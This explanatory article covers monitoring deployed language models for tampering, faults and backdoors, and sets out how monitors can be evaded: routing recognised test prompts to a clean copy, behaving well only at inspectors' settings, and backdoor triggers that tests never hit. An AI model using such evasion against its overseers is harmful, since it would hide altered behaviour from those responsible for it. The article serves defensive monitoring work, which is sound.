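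With a false-alarm rate of 5%, the test had a median detection rate of 77.4% across models whose weights had been compressed or whose output carried a hidden watermark. It was much worse at telling 16-bit weights from 32-bit ones.

Gao and colleagues audited 31 commercial services that offered Meta's Llama models in summer 2024, for less than $1 per audit. They flagged 11 services whose outputs differed from those of Meta's published weights. One differed about as much as a different company's model would have. This doesn't mean anyone had tampered with it, since providers often compress models to save money, and only two of the nine providers disclosed changes of this kind. Liang, a co-author, co-founded Together AI, whose services passed every test, and the paper declares this conflict of interest.

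Agents need a slightly different comparison, because their actions matter more than their wording. *AgentProv* (2026) uses fixed requests with a known list of possible tool choices and compares how often the model makes each choice. The airline could use this approach to check how often its assistant opens the refund tool, asks a question or passes the customer to a person.

### Watching a single token

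Frequent tests are expensive if each one needs a long answer. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) describes a test that sends only the letter "x" and requests one token in reply, along with the log probabilities of the leading candidates for that token. The test averages each candidate's log probability over ten requests and compares the averages with earlier ones. Changing any substantial part of a model tends to shift these averages slightly, whatever the prompt.

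To compare methods, the researchers made 290 altered versions of five models by retraining them slightly, deleting some weights or adding noise. The table gives the AUC, which is the probability that a test gives a higher score to an altered model than to an unaltered one. Guessing would give an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect test would give 1. The costs are for hourly tests at OpenAI's GPT-4.1 prices.

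| Method | AUC | Cost per year |
|---|---|---|
| Token probabilities | 0.915 | $0.14 |
| 100 multiple-choice algebra questions | 0.878 | $332 |
| Model Equality Testing | 0.670 | $146 |

The margins of error for the first two methods overlap, so the clearest advantage of using token probabilities is the lower price. Model Equality Testing did poorly partly because many of the alterations were tiny, some of them a single step of retraining.

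Chauvin and colleagues also tracked 189 live services for over four months and found 37 suspected changes, 34 of them to models with public weights. They asked some providers about earlier suspected changes. Two replied that they couldn't share details, and two didn't answer. The method can detect a change but can't identify what changed, and only 23% of the services they could reach on one large marketplace returned probabilities.

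Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026), in *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, found a way to do without them. They look for prompts on which two tokens are tied for first place, so that even at temperature zero the model sometimes gives one and sometimes the other. A small change to the weights breaks the tie, and the model then gives the same token every time. Suppose a tester has five such prompts and sends each one three times. An unaltered model that splits evenly would give three identical replies to one prompt a quarter of the time, but to all five only

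$$\left(\tfrac{1}{4}\right)^5 = \tfrac{1}{1{,}024}$$

of the time. An altered model that had lost all five ties would do so always.

The method reached an AUC of 0.9 for $2.20 a year, while a version of Model Equality Testing needed $67 to reach 0.88. Daily tests of 53 live services over 23 days found eight lasting changes. Together AI's public record confirms one of them, the replacement of a Mistral model with a newer, larger one.

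A tied prompt is sensitive to changes in a model, but it gives almost no information about damage. In Yamamoto and Matsuura's experiment, the damage affected questions that the model already sometimes got wrong.

### Recomputing answers on a trusted machine

An operator with a clean copy of the weights can check the answers that users actually received. Karvonen and colleagues make this practical by using the random seed, the number from which the software generates its "random" choices. Many systems choose a token by giving each candidate i the score

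$$z_i = \ell_i + T \times g_i$$

where ℓ is the model's own score for the token, T is the temperature and g is random noise generated from the seed. The highest z wins. Anyone with the same weights, text and seed can recalculate these scores and should nearly always get the same winner.

Suppose the airline's assistant wrote "Your ticket isn't refundable". For the third word, the trusted machine calculates a z of 5.3 for "is" and 3.1 for "isn't", a gap of 2.2 in favour of "is". Rounding can reverse the order of two tokens whose scores are almost equal, but it very rarely produces a gap this wide. The checker caps each gap so that a few extreme values don't dominate, then averages the gaps over many tokens. When nothing is wrong, over 98% of tokens match exactly and the average is close to zero.

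Checking an answer is also faster than generating it, because the trusted machine already has the whole answer and can process all the tokens in one pass. It can typically process three to five times as many tokens per second this way.

The method detected weights compressed to four bits with an AUC above 0.999 after 300 tokens. Subtler changes, such as a compressed KV cache, took 1,000 to 5,000 tokens to detect. Karvonen and colleagues also simulated a bug that chose 1% of tokens at random from the model's top few candidates, ignoring their scores, which is similar to the faults that affected Claude. The test detected the bug easily in Llama 3.1 8B. In a larger Qwen model, where the verifier accepted results from several types of GPU as normal, the standard version of the test missed the mildest form of the bug. A version that gave more weight to rare, large gaps recovered most of the lost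 detection performance. At a few dollars per million tokens, checking 10,000 tokens costs a few cents.

For still faster detection, the serving machine can send a compressed fingerprint of the model's internal activity with each answer. Two tokens are then enough to reveal four-bit weights. But a matching fingerprint only shows that the right model processed the text, so a dishonest provider could write anything, run it through that model and send a fingerprint that matches.

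Recomputing an answer on a trusted machine won't reveal an altered file if that machine loaded the same file. It will also miss a changed system prompt if the checker copies the prompt from the live system, so the checker should use the approved prompt. Only someone with the weights can recompute answers, which for a closed model means the developer. Cryptographic proofs could in principle show an outsider that the right model produced an answer, but at the speeds Karvonen and colleagues quote, proving one 2,000-token answer would take about 41 days.

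### How many answers does a test need?

None of these methods measures whether a model has become more harmful. For that, the operator has to count harmful actions, and the counts have to be large. Rubey and colleagues recorded a rise from 33.3% to 42.2% in one model after random faults, on too few runs to rule out chance. Suppose the rise is real and an operator wants an 80% chance of detecting it, with a 5% chance of a false alarm if nothing has changed. The number of runs needed before the change, and again after it, is about

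$$n = \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2\,\big[p_1(1-p_1) + p_2(1-p_2)\big]}{(p_2 - p_1)^2}$$

where 1.96 and 0.84 are the standard values for a 5% false-alarm rate and an 80% detection rate. With the two percentages, this gives

$$n = \frac{7.85 \times (0.222 + 0.244)}{0.089^2} \approx 460$$

Collecting a few hundred runs on each side of the change is practical, but the calculation assumes that every run after the change uses the damaged model. The routing fault that Anthropic described in 2025 initially affected only 0.8% of requests to one model. If a fault affected the same share of requests and raised harmful actions on them by the same 8.9 percentage points, the overall rate would rise by 0.008 × 8.9, or about 0.07 points, from 33.3% to about 33.37%. The same formula then gives about 6.9 million runs on each side. A copy of a model that handles 20 requests per second would need four days to produce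 each set, and a person or an automated system would have to judge every run.

The number of runs needed rises sharply because the formula divides by the square of the difference. A fault that affects a tenth of requests makes the difference ten times smaller, so detecting it takes nearly a hundred times as many runs. Real traffic would probably be even harder to use, since the 33.3% comes from scenarios designed to provoke bad behaviour and most customers never create those conditions.

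Testing each copy of the model separately can greatly reduce the number of runs needed. If the 0.8% is one faulty copy out of 125, the operator would run 125 separate tests. A 5% false-alarm rate would then produce about six false alarms each time, so each test has to be stricter. With stricter tests, the operator would need about 1,130 runs per copy, or 141,000 in all, which is roughly a fiftieth of the random sample. The operator can also look for extreme results. A single answer with an enormous gap between the chosen token and the expected one is worth investigating even if the day's average looks normal.

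### When the test never meets the trigger

Ordinary tests can miss a backdoor entirely. If the test prompts don't contain the trigger, the altered model behaves almost exactly as the original did, so the difference in the formula is effectively zero and no number of runs is enough. Guessing the trigger isn't realistic, because there are more than 200 billion strings of eight lower-case letters, and a trigger can also be a date, a company's name or an error message.

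The edit might still leave a trace in the model's token probabilities on normal text. These probabilities can reveal a single step of ordinary retraining. But Chauvin and colleagues found it much harder to detect retraining through small adapters, which moved one model's weights about 3,000 times less in a single step. They didn't test edits designed to stay hidden, so their results don't show whether the method would detect a backdoor like Lazarus, which rewires a few dormant neurons.

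Fixed prompts also make monitoring easier to evade, because whoever controls the serving software can learn to recognise the monitor's requests and send them to an unaltered copy of the model. Karvonen and colleagues note that a provider could similarly behave well only at temperature zero if it knew inspectors always used that setting. Test prompts should look like real requests and change often, though changing them makes it harder to compare results over time.

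Recomputing live answers has the best chance of catching a backdoor, because the attacker supplies the trigger. When a compromised agent writes a command to download a script, a clean copy given the same text would almost certainly have written something else. If the operator recomputes a random 1% of answers, the backdoor would have to fire 69 times before the operator had an even chance of checking one of the affected answers, and a single firing may be all the attacker needs. It would make more sense to recompute every answer that contains a command or a payment before the agent carries it out. This still fails if the approved version already had the backdoor.

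### What Anthropic changed after its 2025 faults

After the faults in Claude, Anthropic developed evaluations that distinguish working implementations from broken ones more reliably than its old benchmarks did. It said it would also run quality evaluations continuously on its production systems, where a test request can be misrouted like any other. It added a check to its release process for unexpected characters, such as Thai words in English answers. This check detects only a narrow kind of fault, but it is easy to run and its results are clear.

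The harder problem was Anthropic's privacy rules, which kept engineers from seeing many of the faulty conversations, especially those that users hadn't sent in as feedback. Relaxing the rules would make faults easier to reproduce, but it would also reduce privacy for everyone whose conversation was fine. The company instead promised tools for investigating users' reports without weakening their privacy, and asked users to keep sending them. These reports are a biased sample, however, because people only report errors they notice.

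Synthetic test prompts avoid the privacy problem because they contain nobody's data, so engineers can store them indefinitely. But they may miss a fault that appears only with certain kinds of real request. A compromise would be to recompute a sample of real answers automatically, keep only the scores, and ask for a user's permission before a person reads anything.

A second series of complaints came in spring 2026. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* (2026) traces them to three changes in the company's coding tool and related products: a new default for how much the model reasons, a caching change that dropped the model's earlier reasoning, and a system prompt edit to make it less wordy. This time the company could confirm immediately that the API and the systems that run the model were unaffected, but the complaints lasted six weeks, according to InfoQ's *Anthropic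 Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026). Each change reached a different group of users on a different schedule, so the symptoms again varied widely. Tests of the model would have missed all three changes because they were in the product around it.

### After an alarm

The operator should first stop sending requests to the suspect copy without restarting it. A restart reloads the weights, which may restore normal behaviour, but it also erases the damaged memory, which is the best evidence of what happened. The operator can save the contents of that memory and compare them with a trusted copy. A single flipped bit suggests a hardware fault, while a regular pattern of changes across one layer suggests an attacker. If an attacker is possible, the operator should also revoke the passwords and keys that the machine held, because the attacker could use them to log in to other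 servers even after this one is isolated.

The operator next restores a known-good copy made before the alteration, on a different machine if possible, in case the cause is in the old one's firmware or GPU. Restoring the weights is often not enough. The operator also has to clear the cache, check the system prompt and serving software against their approved versions, and return agent memory to a date before the first false entry. The behavioural tests should then give the same results as before the alteration, and if they don't, the cause is still there.

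A large service can take time to repair even when its engineers know the cause. Anthropic took 12 days to roll out its routing fix to its own platforms and Google's cloud, and was still rolling it out to Amazon's when it published its account.

All this depends on logs. For each request, they should record which copy of the model answered, the versions of the weights and prompt, the settings and the random seed, because all of these are needed to recompute the answer. The serving machines should send these records to an append-only ledger on a separate system, and should not hold that system's administrator passwords. An intruder who controls a server can then send false entries, but can't rewrite the earlier record of how they got in.

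The airline can also use the logs to find out who was affected. If one copy handles 20 requests per second and passed its last test an hour before the alarm, 72,000 answers are in doubt. A clean copy can recompute them and rank the originals by how much they differ from its own answers. Requiring exact matches would be too strict, because rounding alone could cause up to about four mismatches in a 200-token answer. The airline should start with answers that led to actions, such as refunds, cancellations and saved notes, because these actions still have effects after the conversation ends. Keeping full answers for this purpose conflicts with users' privacy, so an operator needs a fixed date for deleting them, which limits how far back it can search.

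### What the law requires

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers developers of frontier models, defined as those trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. These developers must report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, they must tell a suitable authority within 24 hours. The definition includes accessing, changing or stealing a model's weights without authorisation, but only if this results in death or bodily injury. A separate clause covers harm from a catastrophic risk, which the law defines as a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from one incident.

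New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. It gives large developers 72 hours to report incidents, and its amended definition of an incident closely follows California's, including the injury threshold for tampering with weights.

Under these thresholds, the clause on weights would not require a report in either state if an intruder gave a frontier model a secret loyalty and the developer removed it before anyone was hurt. The clause also doesn't cover changes to a system prompt, such as the edits to Grok. As a preventive measure, SB 53 does require developers with annual revenue above $500 million to publish how they protect unreleased weights from unauthorised modification.

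The EU's AI Act regulates the system itself, whether or not it has injured anyone. Article 15 requires high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring or credit scoring, to be accurate, robust and secure throughout their lives. They must be as resilient as possible to errors and faults, including faults in their surroundings. The Act lists backups and fail-safe plans as ways to achieve this. The systems must also resist attempts by outsiders to alter their use, outputs or performance. Where appropriate, this includes measures to prevent, detect and respond to the poisoning of training data and pre-trained components. The article doesn't specify an error rate or how often an operator should test.

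These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026. EU lawmakers agreed that year to postpone them until 2 December 2027 for systems that count as high-risk because of their use, and until 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that already need safety approval. The airline's refund assistant probably falls outside all three laws, because the airline doesn't develop frontier models and answering questions about refunds isn't on the EU's list of high-risk uses.
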